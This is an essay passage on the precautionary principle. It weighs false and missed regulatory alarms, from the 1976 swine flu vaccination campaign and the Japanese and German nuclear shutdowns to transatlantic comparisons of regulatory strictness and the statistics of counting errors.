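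By then doctors had found a different danger, a rare cancer of the immune system that develops around implants, mostly textured ones. The FDA knew of 573 cases and 33 deaths worldwide when it asked the maker Allergan to recall its textured implants in 2019. Under the audit's definition, which asks whether implants posed "the risk originally suspected", the 1992 restriction is probably a false positive. But Hansen and Tickner also excluded cases in which a critic had overlooked another hazard of the same product, and under that rule the restriction is not a false positive.

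## What has mistaken or excessive precaution cost?

Precaution can do harm when a government acts against a hazard that isn't real, or when it acts against a real hazard and makes a different one worse. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four cases of the first kind, and the best documented is the American campaign to vaccinate everybody against swine flu in 1976. The second kind has probably killed far more people, though the estimates are less reliable.

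### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread through Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey. Most of the sick soldiers had that winter's ordinary flu, but five, including one who died, had a swine flu virus related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 cases that led to hospitalization or death, and estimates from antibodies that up to about 230 recruits had caught the virus. None of the patients interviewed had been near pigs, so the virus was passing from person to person. It had disappeared from the camp by the end of February, and nobody ever isolated that strain elsewhere.

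Many flu specialists were already expecting a pandemic. New strains had appeared in 1947, 1957 and 1968, which suggested a cycle of about eleven years. Another theory was that old viruses returned after sixty or seventy years, when few people still had immunity, which meant the 1918 virus was nearly due. Scientists also believed that a major epidemic had followed every new strain. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, explains why there was no such eleven-year cycle. The 1947 strain was only a variant of an existing virus, and the four recognised pandemics since 1890 came 28, 39 and 11 years apart.

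The government's vaccine advisers met on 10 March at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. Most of them seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they didn't discuss figures. They had to decide quickly because manufacturers grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and farmers were about to slaughter the roosters. One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. David Sencer, the CDC's director, and his staff had already dismissed that option. Immunity takes two weeks to develop after an injection, and they thought air travellers would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. In 1957 clinics had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks.

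Sencer planned to vaccinate the whole population before the next winter. His memorandum, quoted in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), argued that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress provided $135 million.

The case for hurrying then weakened. By early April nobody had found further spread anywhere in the world, and British volunteers deliberately infected with the virus developed only mild to moderate symptoms. That spring a panel of 15 experts put the chance of more swine flu outbreaks at 10 per cent, and thought an epidemic would resemble those of 1957 and 1968 more than that of 1918. But officials had never decided what evidence would make them store the vaccine instead of using it. The manufacturers refused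 to release it until the government accepted liability for side effects, which delayed the first deliveries from July to October.

Clinics vaccinated between 40 and 45 million people in ten weeks. Doctors then began to report that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that causes paralysis and is occasionally fatal. The government suspended the programme on 16 December.

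The national investigation, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), identified 1,098 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome over four months, 532 of them in recently vaccinated people. It estimated just under one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations, or about 400 in all. Doctors who had heard of the link might have been more likely to diagnose the syndrome in vaccinated patients, so neurologists later rechecked the records from Michigan and Minnesota without knowing who had been vaccinated. *Reassessment of the association between Guillain-Barré syndrome and receipt of swine influenza* (1991) reports that they rejected about 30 per cent of the diagnoses among both vaccinated and unvaccinated patients, and that the vaccinated still had seven times the risk. *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*, a trade-press article,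 cites a reported 25 deaths among the patients, some of whom would presumably have fallen ill anyway.

*The Swine Flu Program* (Ahart 1977), testimony from Congress's auditors, reports that the federal government had spent about $103 million on the swine flu programme by September 1977, and state and local agencies an estimated $24 million. People who blamed the vaccine for injuries filed thousands of claims. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and Hansen and Tickner put the full cost of the lawsuits at about $100 million. Together, the programme and the lawsuits cost roughly $225 million. The General Accounting Office's *Questions on the Swine Flu Program* (1977) adds that the programme drew money away from venereal disease control and school vaccinations, with effects that nobody could measure.

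Making the vaccine was reasonable. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, so even a 10 per cent chance of another meant 3,300 to 7,000 expected deaths. Injecting it in October is much harder to defend, because eight months had passed with no sign that the virus was spreading, and vaccinating healthy people carries a risk that storing vaccine does not. Ahart wanted future programmes to have formal re-evaluations at fixed points. Sencer and Millar still think it is better to overreact when lives are at stake, but they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating deserves "serious question and debate".

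### Saccharin, irradiated food and maize

In 1977 Canadian researchers reported bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of saccharin. American law barred food additives that caused cancer in animals, so the FDA proposed a ban. Cyclamates were already illegal, so banning saccharin would have left diabetics with no calorie-free sweetener. After a public outcry, Congress required a warning label instead. Scientists later concluded that saccharin causes the tumours through a process in rats that appears irrelevant to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Nobody could have known this in 1977, so the label was a reasonable decision. It also imposed little burden, since people who doubted the danger could go on using saccharin.

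The FDA was also reasonable to withdraw permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, because some animals fed irradiated food had produced fewer surviving offspring. The long wait that followed is harder to judge. When the FDA reviewed more than 400 studies in the early 1980s, it found only five good enough to support the safety of irradiated food on their own. The World Health Organization had declared in 1981 that food irradiated at ordinary doses was safe, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983 and other foods later. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. But shoppers were reluctant to buy irradiated food even when it was legal, so earlier approval might have saved much less.

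Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed about 15 per cent of the American maize crop in 1970. Most of the country's maize shared a genetic trait that made it vulnerable. Expecting another bad year, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more in 1971. The blight returned but did far less damage, probably because the weather had changed, and farmers harvested a surplus. Given the 1970 losses, the extra planting was sensible insurance.

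All four decisions were therefore defensible when officials first made them. The serious mistake was to stick with the swine flu decision as the evidence changed.

### Nuclear shutdowns in Japan and Germany

Nuclear accidents are a real hazard, so closing reactors is not a false positive, but it may be a bad risk-risk trade-off if the replacement power kills more people than the reactors would have. After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, Japan gradually stopped all its reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38 per cent in some regions.

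In a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used regional differences in price rises to estimate how much less electricity people used, and then how many more died in very cold weather. Their estimate was at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded in the same way, the national total would be about 4,600. They compared this with about 1,200 deaths from the evacuation around the plant and a projected 130 eventual deaths from radiation.

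The main weakness is that the disaster changed much else at the same time. The government was urging people to save electricity, world fuel prices were moving, and the regions that depended most on nuclear power may have differed in other ways. Japan also could not have kept every reactor running, since Fukushima had exposed serious failings in protection against tsunamis. A fairer comparison would be with a shorter shutdown for inspections and repairs, which would have caused fewer deaths.

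Germany closed almost half its nuclear capacity in 2011 and its last three reactors in April 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly records from power stations to model how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Most of the replacement electricity came from coal and imports. In their 2019 draft, they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year and that the total cost was $12 billion a year.

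The three economists estimated these deaths by multiplying the extra pollution by a risk taken from other research, so the total cost depends heavily on that risk and on the money value given to a life. The version published in 2022 gives a lower total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Even so, the economists argue that Germany would have to greatly overestimate the danger of accidents for the closures to be worthwhile. Their result is more convincing than the Japanese one because physical records show which power stations ran, and the harm from coal smoke is well established. But it applies to closing reactors before coal plants, and a country that replaced its reactors with wind or solar power would get a different result.

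### Golden rice and slow drug approval

Golden rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. Scientists announced the first version of the rice in 2000, but no government approved it for farmers to grow until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked the permit in 2024.

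In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. They started from the disease that the rice might prevent and assumed that farmers would have adopted it gradually. They calculated that the delay made economic sense only if the objections to the rice were worth at least $199 million a year.

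The estimate of 1.4 million life-years lost is weakest in its assumption that golden rice was ready in the early 2000s. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a better one did not appear until 2005. Later field trials had disappointing yields. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in Asia, argued in 2016 that breeding problems explained the delay better than activism did. Supporters of golden rice reply that strict rules on field trials slowed the breeding. Both sides are probably right, so precaution cannot be blamed for all of the lost life-years.

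The evidence on medicines is better because regulators have changed how quickly they approve them. After Congress required proof of effectiveness in 1962, the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year fell by more than half. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the fall with what earlier trends predicted, and concluded that the law hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their drug purchases. But new drugs became scarcer in other countries too, so the law cannot explain the whole decline. The same requirement, imposed earlier, would have kept DES from pregnant women.

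A 1992 law provides a cleaner test. It let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and work to deadlines, and approvals became much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues calculated in 2008 that earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm from drugs that were approved under the new system and later withdrawn at no more than 56,000 life-years. However, they estimated the gains by converting sales figures into years of life, not by counting patients, and their estimate of the harm leaves out dangerous drugs that stayed on sale. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported the same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers looks like a clear improvement, but these figures provide little information about the effects of demanding less evidence, which is a different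 policy.

### Does strict precaution forbid everything?

Defenders and critics of precaution disagree about what kind of mistake the swine flu programme was. Hansen and Tickner count it as needless action against a disease. Henry Miller, a former FDA official, and Gregory Conko, writing for the Hoover Institution, treat it as the approval of a harmful vaccine, and so a failure of caution. Both descriptions fit, because vaccinating and not vaccinating each carried a risk.

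Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle, applied strictly, offers no guidance. It would forbid any action that might cause serious harm until somebody proves it safe, but regulation is also an action that can cause harm. Regulation may deprive people of a benefit, as when a government delays a useful drug, or lead them to a dangerous substitute, such as coal. It also costs money, and poorer people tend to die younger. The strict principle therefore forbids a risky activity, regulating it and doing nothing.

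One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Cutting the limit from 50 to 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives or more than a hundred. Some small water companies might close, leaving customers to dig wells that contain even more arsenic. By one disputed estimate, every $7.25 million of regulatory cost leads to one death, which would mean the rule could kill nearly thirty people a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse that figure, but his argument requires only that such deaths be possible, because the strict precautionary principle treats a possible harm as a reason not to proceed.

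The objection defeats the strict version, but it does not favour waiting. If every option carries a risk, so does leaving a suspected hazard alone, and the sensible course is to compare the options. Sunstein largely accepts this, calling the weaker versions unobjectionable and approving of cheap steps against uncertain dangers. Hansen and Tickner, who defend precaution, also want regulators to compare alternatives, including no action. For the hypothetical solvent K-40, regulators would weigh possible cancers against the fires its substitute would cause, and would also consider ventilation, which reduces the cancer risk without adding to the fire risk.

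Regulators should check claimed trade-offs as carefully as claimed hazards. Miller and Conko say that Peru stopped chlorinating much of its water because of fears about cancer, and so helped spread a cholera epidemic that killed at least 11,000 people in Latin America. In 2005, Joel Tickner and Tami Gouveia-Vigeant instead blamed poor water systems and a lack of money. Precaution can also have good side effects, as when American limits on exhaust fumes brought in catalytic converters, which then forced the removal of lead from petrol.

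A comparison of risks can include only those that somebody has thought of. In 1930, before anyone knew that CFCs damage the ozone layer, someone who carefully compared refrigerants would have chosen CFCs over ammonia.

### Are false positives noticed sooner?

Hansen and Tickner's own cases only partly support their suggestion that false positives may do less lasting harm because over-regulation "can be quickly caught". The swine flu programme ended within ten weeks of the first injections and the extra maize planting after one season, but saccharin carried its warning for 23 years, and 15 years passed between the ban on irradiated bacon and the approval of irradiated spices. Most of these periods are shorter than the delays over asbestos and lead, but the comparison is biased because the list of false positives leaves out any mistaken restrictions that nobody has recognised.

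A ban can also prevent people from collecting the evidence that would overturn it. Millions of Americans kept using saccharin despite its warning label, so researchers could check whether they got more bladder cancer. If the FDA had banned it, researchers would have had far fewer users to study.

Mistaken precautions are also more likely to be reviewed when somebody complains. A company that loses an existing product knows what it has lost and will press for a review. Patients who would have benefited from an unapproved drug usually don't know that it exists. Alexander Schmidt, who headed the FDA in the 1970s, said he could find no case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, while hearings about approvals were too frequent to count. AIDS patients did campaign for faster approval because they knew which drugs they were waiting for.

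Lifting a restriction may not restore what it took away. Japan began restarting reactors in 2015, but only 14 were back in service by the end of 2024, and Germany is dismantling its reactors. The claim that mistaken restrictions are quickly caught is most convincing for a product that stays on sale under a warning or a limit, and least convincing for a medicine or a crop that never reaches anyone.

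## Is Europe more precautionary than the United States?

Many people on both sides of the Atlantic believe that Europe restricts suspected hazards early, while the United States waits for proof of harm. *Whose Precaution After All?* (Wiener 2003) quotes Pascal Lamy, then the EU's trade commissioner, as saying in 1999 that Americans would allow a product if nobody had proved a risk, whereas Europeans would not authorise it if there was a chance of one. Some American officials proudly accepted the contrast. John Graham, who ran the White House office that reviews regulations, told a European audience in 2003 that his government considered the precautionary principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn" (Morag-Levine 2014, *The History of Precaution*).

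Wiener, an American law professor, thinks the belief that Europe is more precautionary than the United States rests on a few conspicuous examples, such as hormones in beef, and on the wording of treaties. If the belief were true, it would be useful, because researchers could compare the results of different policies toward many of the same hazards in two rich societies.

### Vogel's reversal

The political scientist David Vogel thinks the belief is right about recent decades and wrong about earlier ones. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, he argues that American health, safety and environmental rules were likely to be the stricter ones between 1960 and 1990, and that European rules have been since. (He had earlier put the turning point in the mid-1980s.)

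*The politics of risk regulation in Europe and the United States* (Vogel, 2003) gives many examples from the first period. The United States banned most uses of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin on the grounds that they caused cancer, while British officials looked at the same studies and saw no such risk. During the 1960s, nearly four times as many new medicines reached patients in Britain as in the United States. The paper also cites a comparison of siting rules for liquefied gas terminals. The site that Britain approved in Scotland would have failed California's criteria, while the British criteria would have allowed a terminal in Los Angeles harbour.

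In the later examples, Europe was stricter. The EU banned certain plastic softeners in soft toys in 1999, when American officials had only advised companies to limit them. It made manufacturers responsible for recycling old cars and electronics, and it ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States did not. Vogel acknowledges that American rules remained stricter on car exhaust, raw-milk cheese and second-hand smoke.

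His explanation for the change starts with scandals that destroyed Europeans' trust in their regulators. The most damaging one concerned beef.

### Mad cow disease, 1986 to 1996

When British vets identified BSE in 1986, it raised the question of whether people could catch it. In 1988 the government banned the feed that was spreading the disease among cattle, and in 1989 it barred brains, spinal cords and some other organs from human food. But it kept telling the public that beef was safe, which nobody had shown. Researchers had passed the disease to mice, and in 1990 a pet cat died of something very similar, so it could evidently cross from one species to another.

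The European Commission accepted the British assurances and placed only limited restrictions on British beef. It was advised by a veterinary committee with a British chairman, whose thinking mostly followed that of Britain's agriculture ministry. In March 1996 the British government announced that ten people had variant CJD, the human form of BSE, and had probably caught it through exposure to BSE. The Commission then banned exports of British beef worldwide. By 2003 vets had confirmed BSE in about 178,000 British cattle. Far fewer people died of variant CJD than many had feared.

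The warning lag was ten years if the export ban was the first effective action. But the 1989 ban on organs probably kept much of the infected tissue out of food, even though slaughterhouses often broke it, and if that ban counts, the lag was only three years. A public inquiry concluded in 2000 that ministers had sincerely thought the risk was remote and had not lied, but that their campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. That seems fair. The ministers' guess was reasonable, since people had eaten sheep with scrapie for centuries without apparent harm, but they were wrong to present it as a finding.

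Some officials then became very strict about beef that was probably safe. In October 1999 the EU's scientific committee unanimously judged British beef no riskier than other European beef if Britain followed the agreed controls. France's new food safety agency replied that the risk was not totally under control. The French government kept its ban until 2002, although the European Court of Justice had ruled against it in 2001. Vogel suggests that the ban also reassured French shoppers about French beef.

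### Contaminated blood, green parties and the single market

A public health scandal gave French officials their own reason for caution. In the 1980s, French haemophiliacs caught HIV from contaminated blood products, and Vogel links more than 1,000 deaths to the decisions of officials and doctors. Their accusers said they had screened donors poorly, delayed an American blood test to help a French institute, and knowingly let patients receive contaminated products. Courts convicted three senior medical officials, and a former prime minister stood trial. Afterwards, ministers accepted nearly everything the food safety agency recommended because they feared facing the same charges.

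The blood scandal explains less of the difference between Europe and the United States than BSE does, because roughly half of American haemophiliacs also caught HIV from contaminated blood products. A failure like this may make officials strict about one kind of risk without changing how they treat others.

The other causes Vogel identifies are political. Green parties had joined four national governments in the EU by 1999, and successive treaties gave more power to the European Parliament, where environmental groups had influence. The single market also meant that a failure in one country now exposed shoppers in all of them. In his summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Vogel adds that Sweden, Finland and Austria, all keen on environmental rules, joined the EU in 1995, just as Republicans took control of the US Congress and turned against regulation. The last major American environmental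 laws date from 1990.

He also argues that American agencies came to demand more scientific proof and more analysis of costs and benefits. This is the weakest of his causes, because the timing does not fit a reversal in 1990. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, point out that Presidents Carter and Reagan had ordered such analysis at least a decade earlier, and that the EU adopted it as well after 2001.

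### One hundred risks drawn at random

Vogel inferred this shift from cases he had chosen himself. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) looked for it in a random sample of risks. They searched for every list of risks in studies of risk perception and in official rankings since 1970, and found 403 lists containing 11,992 risks in their original wording. They dropped those from outside Europe and the United States and merged duplicates such as "policework" and "being a policeman". They then drew 100 risks at random from the 2,878 that remained.

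Two of the researchers then compared the American and European rules on each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004. They generally used American federal law unless a state had acted earlier or more strictly. For Europe they used EU law, and also tried to find the strictest national rule. A year scored +1 if Europe was stricter, −1 if the United States was, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell. The researchers rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3, then multiplied the score by that rating and divided by 3 to get the year's weighted score. A risk's final score is its average over the 35 years.

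Suppose the United States restricted a solvent in 1975 and Europe matched the rule in 1985. The solvent would score −1 for ten years and 0 for the other 25, an average of −0.29. If the researchers' confidence was 2 out of 3 throughout, the weighted score would be −0.19. Averaging over the years therefore makes an earlier rule count for more, without a separate measure of timing.

On a scale from −1 to +1, the average over all 100 risks was +0.04 with the weights and −0.02 without them. Neither differs significantly from zero. The test statistic that Hammitt and colleagues report for the weighted average implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.11, so a large average difference in either direction is very unlikely.

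| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or more complex | 12 |

Europe became slightly stricter relative to the United States after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the weighted average rose by 0.06 and the unweighted average by 0.12. The same change would occur if three to six risks out of 100 switched completely from stricter regulation in America to stricter regulation in Europe. The rise after 1989 was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and some of it may not be real, because the American team found old European rules harder to trace than old American ones.

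Random drawing also produced some odd cases. Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, list most of the 100 risks with their scores. Sake had the greatest American precaution (−0.67), and drinking and driving had the greatest European precaution (+0.83). Roller coasters, amusement park rides, and "circuses and amusement and theme parks" are three separate entries with the same score, and genetic engineering appears in four entries, so the sample is effectively smaller than 100.

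Hammitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the scoring. They scored the rules as written and ignored enforcement. They counted a slightly stricter rule the same as a much stricter one, and a trivial risk the same as a deadly one. Twelve of the 33 ties are risks for which they found no rules, and they also scored unclear comparisons as ties by default, so the method is biased towards finding no difference. The scores also end in 2004, two years before the EU adopted REACH, its wide-ranging law on chemicals, so they are a poor guide to the present.

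### Strict about hormones, strict about BSE

Wiener and three other editors republished the scores in a 2011 book, *The Reality of Precaution*, with detailed case studies. These show that Europe and the United States could each be strict about some risks and relaxed about others, even when the risks came from the same food.

American farmers have given cattle growth hormones since 1954, when the government approved the hormone DES for this use. In 1985 the EU banned growth hormones in its own cattle and in imported meat because of fears about cancer, although a scientific working group had found no risk to health. The ban took effect in 1989, and the United States and Canada later challenged it at the World Trade Organization. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety, a country that goes beyond international standards must base its rule on an assessment of the risk. The WTO's appeal body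 ruled in 1998 that the EU had not done so.

That ruling established only that the EU had not assessed the hormones properly, not that they were harmless. The EU kept its ban and accepted American tariffs on roughly $100 million of its exports a year. A settlement in 2009 gave hormone-free beef easier access to Europe and left the ban in place. Nobody has shown that treated beef has made anyone ill, but a small added risk of cancer would be almost impossible to detect, so the case is unresolved.

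On BSE, the United States was more precautionary than Europe. It banned British beef earlier than the EU did and kept the ban for longer. It also turned away blood donors who had spent more than three months in Britain between 1980 and 1996. The Food and Drug Administration called this a "precautionary measure", and when it acted, no study had shown that people could catch the human form of the disease from blood. British doctors later traced a few cases to transfusions, so the suspicion was correct. The agency dropped the restriction in 2022. The earlier contamination of blood supplies with HIV may well have made American officials stricter about blood.

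Foreign producers bore much of the cost of both beef policies, which probably made them easier to adopt, although the hormone ban bound European farmers too. The book's editors considered broader explanations, including electoral systems and liability law, and found none that predicted which side would be stricter about a given risk. They thought the most promising clue was that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example of it. This fits BSE in Britain and terrorism in the United States. But a memorable example is easy to find after the fact, so the idea needs testing on risks where nobody yet knows which side will be stricter.

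### A random sample or the important cases?

The two camps agree about most individual hazards. Both find that Europe has been stricter than the United States since 1990 on beef hormones, genetically modified food, chemicals and climate change. They disagree about which hazards the comparison should include.

Vogel limits his claim to risks that businesses cause, because he thinks these have their own politics. He wants to study the ones that matter, judged by their cost, political prominence or the harm at stake. This is a reasonable aim. A historian of transatlantic trade conflict would learn little from sake and roller coasters, and an average that counts them as much as climate change could hide a real shift in the policies people care about.

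Wiener and colleagues reply that hazards chosen for their prominence cannot support a general claim, and that Vogel's limits on which risks count are hard to apply. For example, Vogel leaves out mad cow disease in blood on the grounds that business did not cause it, but farms, feed makers and blood banks are businesses. They also tested his claim on their own sample of 100 risks. They judged that business had caused at least 80 of these, directly or indirectly, and that only five of those, about 6 per cent, had gone from being regulated more strictly in the United States to being regulated more strictly in Europe.

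That test is too narrow to refute Vogel. He says that Europe and the United States changed places on only some risks, and that neither had strict rules on others, such as climate change, before 1990. A fairer test of his claim is to compare the 21 risks that moved towards Europe with the 14 that moved the other way. The split favours his claim, but one at least as uneven would occur by chance about three times in ten. The shift was largest for ecological risks, at 0.19, compared with 0.07 for health and 0.05 for safety. This fits his emphasis on environmental policy, though the three groups overlap heavily.

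Wiener and colleagues have the stronger argument about the importance of the risks. Tobacco and fine soot particles probably cause more illness and death than anything else in either book, and the United States has been stricter about both since 1990. Europe's climate policy may even have made its air worse. European governments pushed carmakers to cut carbon dioxide, and diesel cars emit less of it but more soot. Fabry and Garbasso report that diesel's share of new car sales in Europe grew from 28 per cent in 2000 to over 52 per cent in 2010. In the United States, it was about 1 per cent.

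The reviewer Adam Burgess accepted that Wiener's side had the stronger evidence but still leaned towards Vogel, because precaution had become part of how Europe saw itself. Wiener and colleagues replied that seeing oneself as precautionary is different from having precautionary policies. They are right about average strictness, and the random sample is the best evidence available. Vogel's account remains useful as a history of a smaller group of prominent disputes.

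### Permission to act

Morag-Levine argues that Vogel and Wiener both measured the wrong thing by comparing how early and how strictly governments acted. The precautionary principle can require governments to act on uncertain evidence, or merely permit them to. Most of the transatlantic disputes, including the one over hormones, were about whether governments were permitted to act.

European courts do seem consistently more willing than American ones to defer to regulators. In 2002 a European court upheld a ban on feeding the antibiotic virginiamycin to livestock, although the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised against the ban. The judges said they must not substitute their view of the facts for that of the EU institutions. In the 1980 benzene case, by contrast, the US Supreme Court required regulators to show a significant risk before acting. Morag-Levine traces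 the difference to the common law, under which judges rather than officials decided whether a nuisance was serious enough to stop. But Britain also has the common law, and American courts were sometimes willing to defer too, as the 1976 ruling on leaded petrol shows.

Writing the precautionary principle into law permits governments to act early but doesn't guarantee that they will. EU fisheries policy is subject to the principle, yet ministers repeatedly set aside scientific advice and allowed overfishing. The United States, which has no such principle in its law, closed a huge area of Arctic water to commercial fishing before any had begun there.

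### Strict does not mean right

None of these comparisons measured whether the rules were correct. In *The Politics of Precaution*, Vogel (2012) leaves it to readers to decide whose policies do more good, and Wiener and colleagues call their work mainly descriptive. Hammitt and colleagues did not record when evidence about each risk first appeared or whether any harm followed, so a ban on a harmless product could get the same score as a ban on a deadly one.

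The case study on terrorism shows that the more precautionary side can be wrong about the risk. It treats the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a precaution against weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Britain were willing to take it, while France and Germany declined. By that measure the United States was more precautionary, but inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons.

Strictness can be checked against later evidence only one hazard at a time. The table lists eight on which the two sides clearly differed.

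| Hazard | Stricter side | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | United States | Real |
| CFCs in spray cans | United States | Real |
| BSE | United States | Real |
| Cyclamate sweeteners | United States | Probably harmless |
| Asbestos, since the 1990s | Europe | Real |
| Neonicotinoids | Europe | Real for bees |
| Eating genetically modified food | Europe | No sign of extra risk |
| Growth hormones in beef | Europe | Unresolved |

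The stricter side was right in three of the four American cases and two of the four European ones. These counts are not enough to rank the United States and Europe, because the cases are famous disputes and choosing a few different ones would reverse the order. The harm also varies enormously between cases.

The list of proven false positives is also a poor guide to whether the United States has overreacted more often than Europe. All four that Hansen and Tickner accepted were American decisions, but most of the allegations they checked came from books by American authors, who naturally complained about their own government.

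## Can the two kinds of error be counted and weighed fairly?

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with false negatives. Supporting that claim would require counting both errors in the same set of warnings, which nobody seems to have done. The errors would also have to be weighted by harm, because ignoring the warnings about asbestos did more harm than a great many unnecessary warning labels on saccharin would.

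### Why the counts are unreliable

The existing counts are biased because their cases were chosen by outcome. The first *Late lessons* volume collected proven hazards and the audit collected complaints about over-regulation, so the ratio of 14 false negatives to four false positives doesn't measure how often each error happens. The ratio would have been 30 to four if the editors had commissioned more chapters. Lists of false alarms have the same flaw, since their compilers looked for scares that had faded.

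Starting from warnings instead of outcomes would fix this, but there is no list of all the warnings ever made. Hammitt and colleagues faced a similar problem when they wanted to sample risks at random and found no comprehensive list. A full-time researcher and six part-time assistants spent about a year building one. It came mostly from academic studies in English, and it included what people worried about but not who gave the first warning or when.

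Warnings that proved wrong are especially hard to find. In 1948 Bernard Laplan conjectured that DES might harm the next generation. Historians know about this because the drug did turn out to be harmful and somebody went back through the journals. A similar conjecture about a drug that proved safe has probably gone unnoticed.

People who search old journals for early warnings already know the outcome, which can make it seem more predictable than it was. This hindsight bias affects which evidence they call the "first warning". The history of DES begins in 1938 with cancers in mice. The case against saccharin also began with tumours in rodents, but those are treated as the source of a mistake. An official who saw both sets of results without the chemicals' names might not have known which to believe.

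It also takes much more evidence to show that a product is safe than to show that it is harmful. Eight patients and 32 controls were enough to link DES to a rare cancer. To rule out a one-in-a-thousand risk of such a cancer with 95 per cent confidence, researchers would need about 3,000 exposed people without a single case. If 200 workers had used the hypothetical solvent K-40 for long enough and none had the cancer, the true risk could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, quotes a comparison between people who treat a small negative study as proof of safety and someone who glances round a messy garage, sees no pliers, and decides that there are none.

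This difficulty leaves many cases unresolved, and harmless products probably make up a larger share of these than of the resolved cases. Evidence of a real hazard tends to emerge eventually, but a harmless product can stay under suspicion forever. There are exceptions, such as the chemical PFOA in the Teflon case, where the evidence of harm came late.

Most of the people who have sorted these cases had a stake in the result. Hansen helped edit a volume that argued for precaution, and his critic Cox had industry clients. Hansen and Tickner suggest that claims of over-regulation are sometimes part of a deliberate industry strategy, which may well be true, but such claims can still be right.

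### Three percentages from one audit

Besides the four false positives, Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases include 32 unresolved cases and 11 alarms that did not lead to regulation. The share of false positives depends on whether the calculation includes the last two groups.

| Cases included | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 | 4 | 4.5% |
| 45, without the unregulated alarms and unresolved cases | 4 | 8.9% |
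| 77, without the unregulated alarms, counting half the unresolved cases as false | 20 | 26% |

The 4.5 per cent is too low even on the audit's own terms, because it includes alarms that never led to regulation and so could not have been regulatory false positives. The 8.9 per cent assumes that the unresolved cases will divide as the resolved ones did, which is doubtful. The 26 per cent rests on a guess about the 32 unresolved cases. The share among the 77 could be anywhere from 5 per cent, if none of those 32 were false, to 47 per cent, if all of them were.

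The 88 cases are all complaints, so none of these figures is the error rate of precaution, the share of all precautionary measures that turned out to be needless. Suppose regulators had taken 2,000 precautionary measures over the same decades. If the audit included every mistake, the error rate would be 0.2 per cent. If another 396 mistakes went unnoticed, perhaps because nobody missed the useful products they kept off the market, the error rate would be 20 per cent, but the audit's findings would be the same.

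Hansen and Tickner also point out that court challenges, cost-benefit rules and slow procedures often stop agencies from acting on uncertain evidence. This weakens their conclusion that the fear of false positives is misplaced, because regulators who seldom take precautions will take few needless ones, and would take more if they were bolder.

Even a correct rate for the past might not apply to new products, because it depends on how many of them are dangerous. Greiner, who compares regulation to a diagnostic test, gives this formula for the share of restrictions that are mistaken:

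(1 − Sp)(1 − P) / [Se × P + (1 − Sp)(1 − P)]

In Greiner's example, a regulator restricts 99 per cent of dangerous products and leaves alone 80 per cent of harmless ones. If 80 per cent of products are dangerous, only about 5 per cent of its restrictions are mistaken. But if 100 products out of 1,000 are dangerous, the regulator correctly restricts 99 and wrongly restricts 180, so about 65 per cent of its restrictions are mistaken, even though it is just as good at telling dangerous products from harmless ones.

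A second assessment of every suspect product would cut the 180 mistaken restrictions to 36 and miss only one more dangerous product, if it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two assessments of the same product often have the same gaps in their data.

### The action threshold

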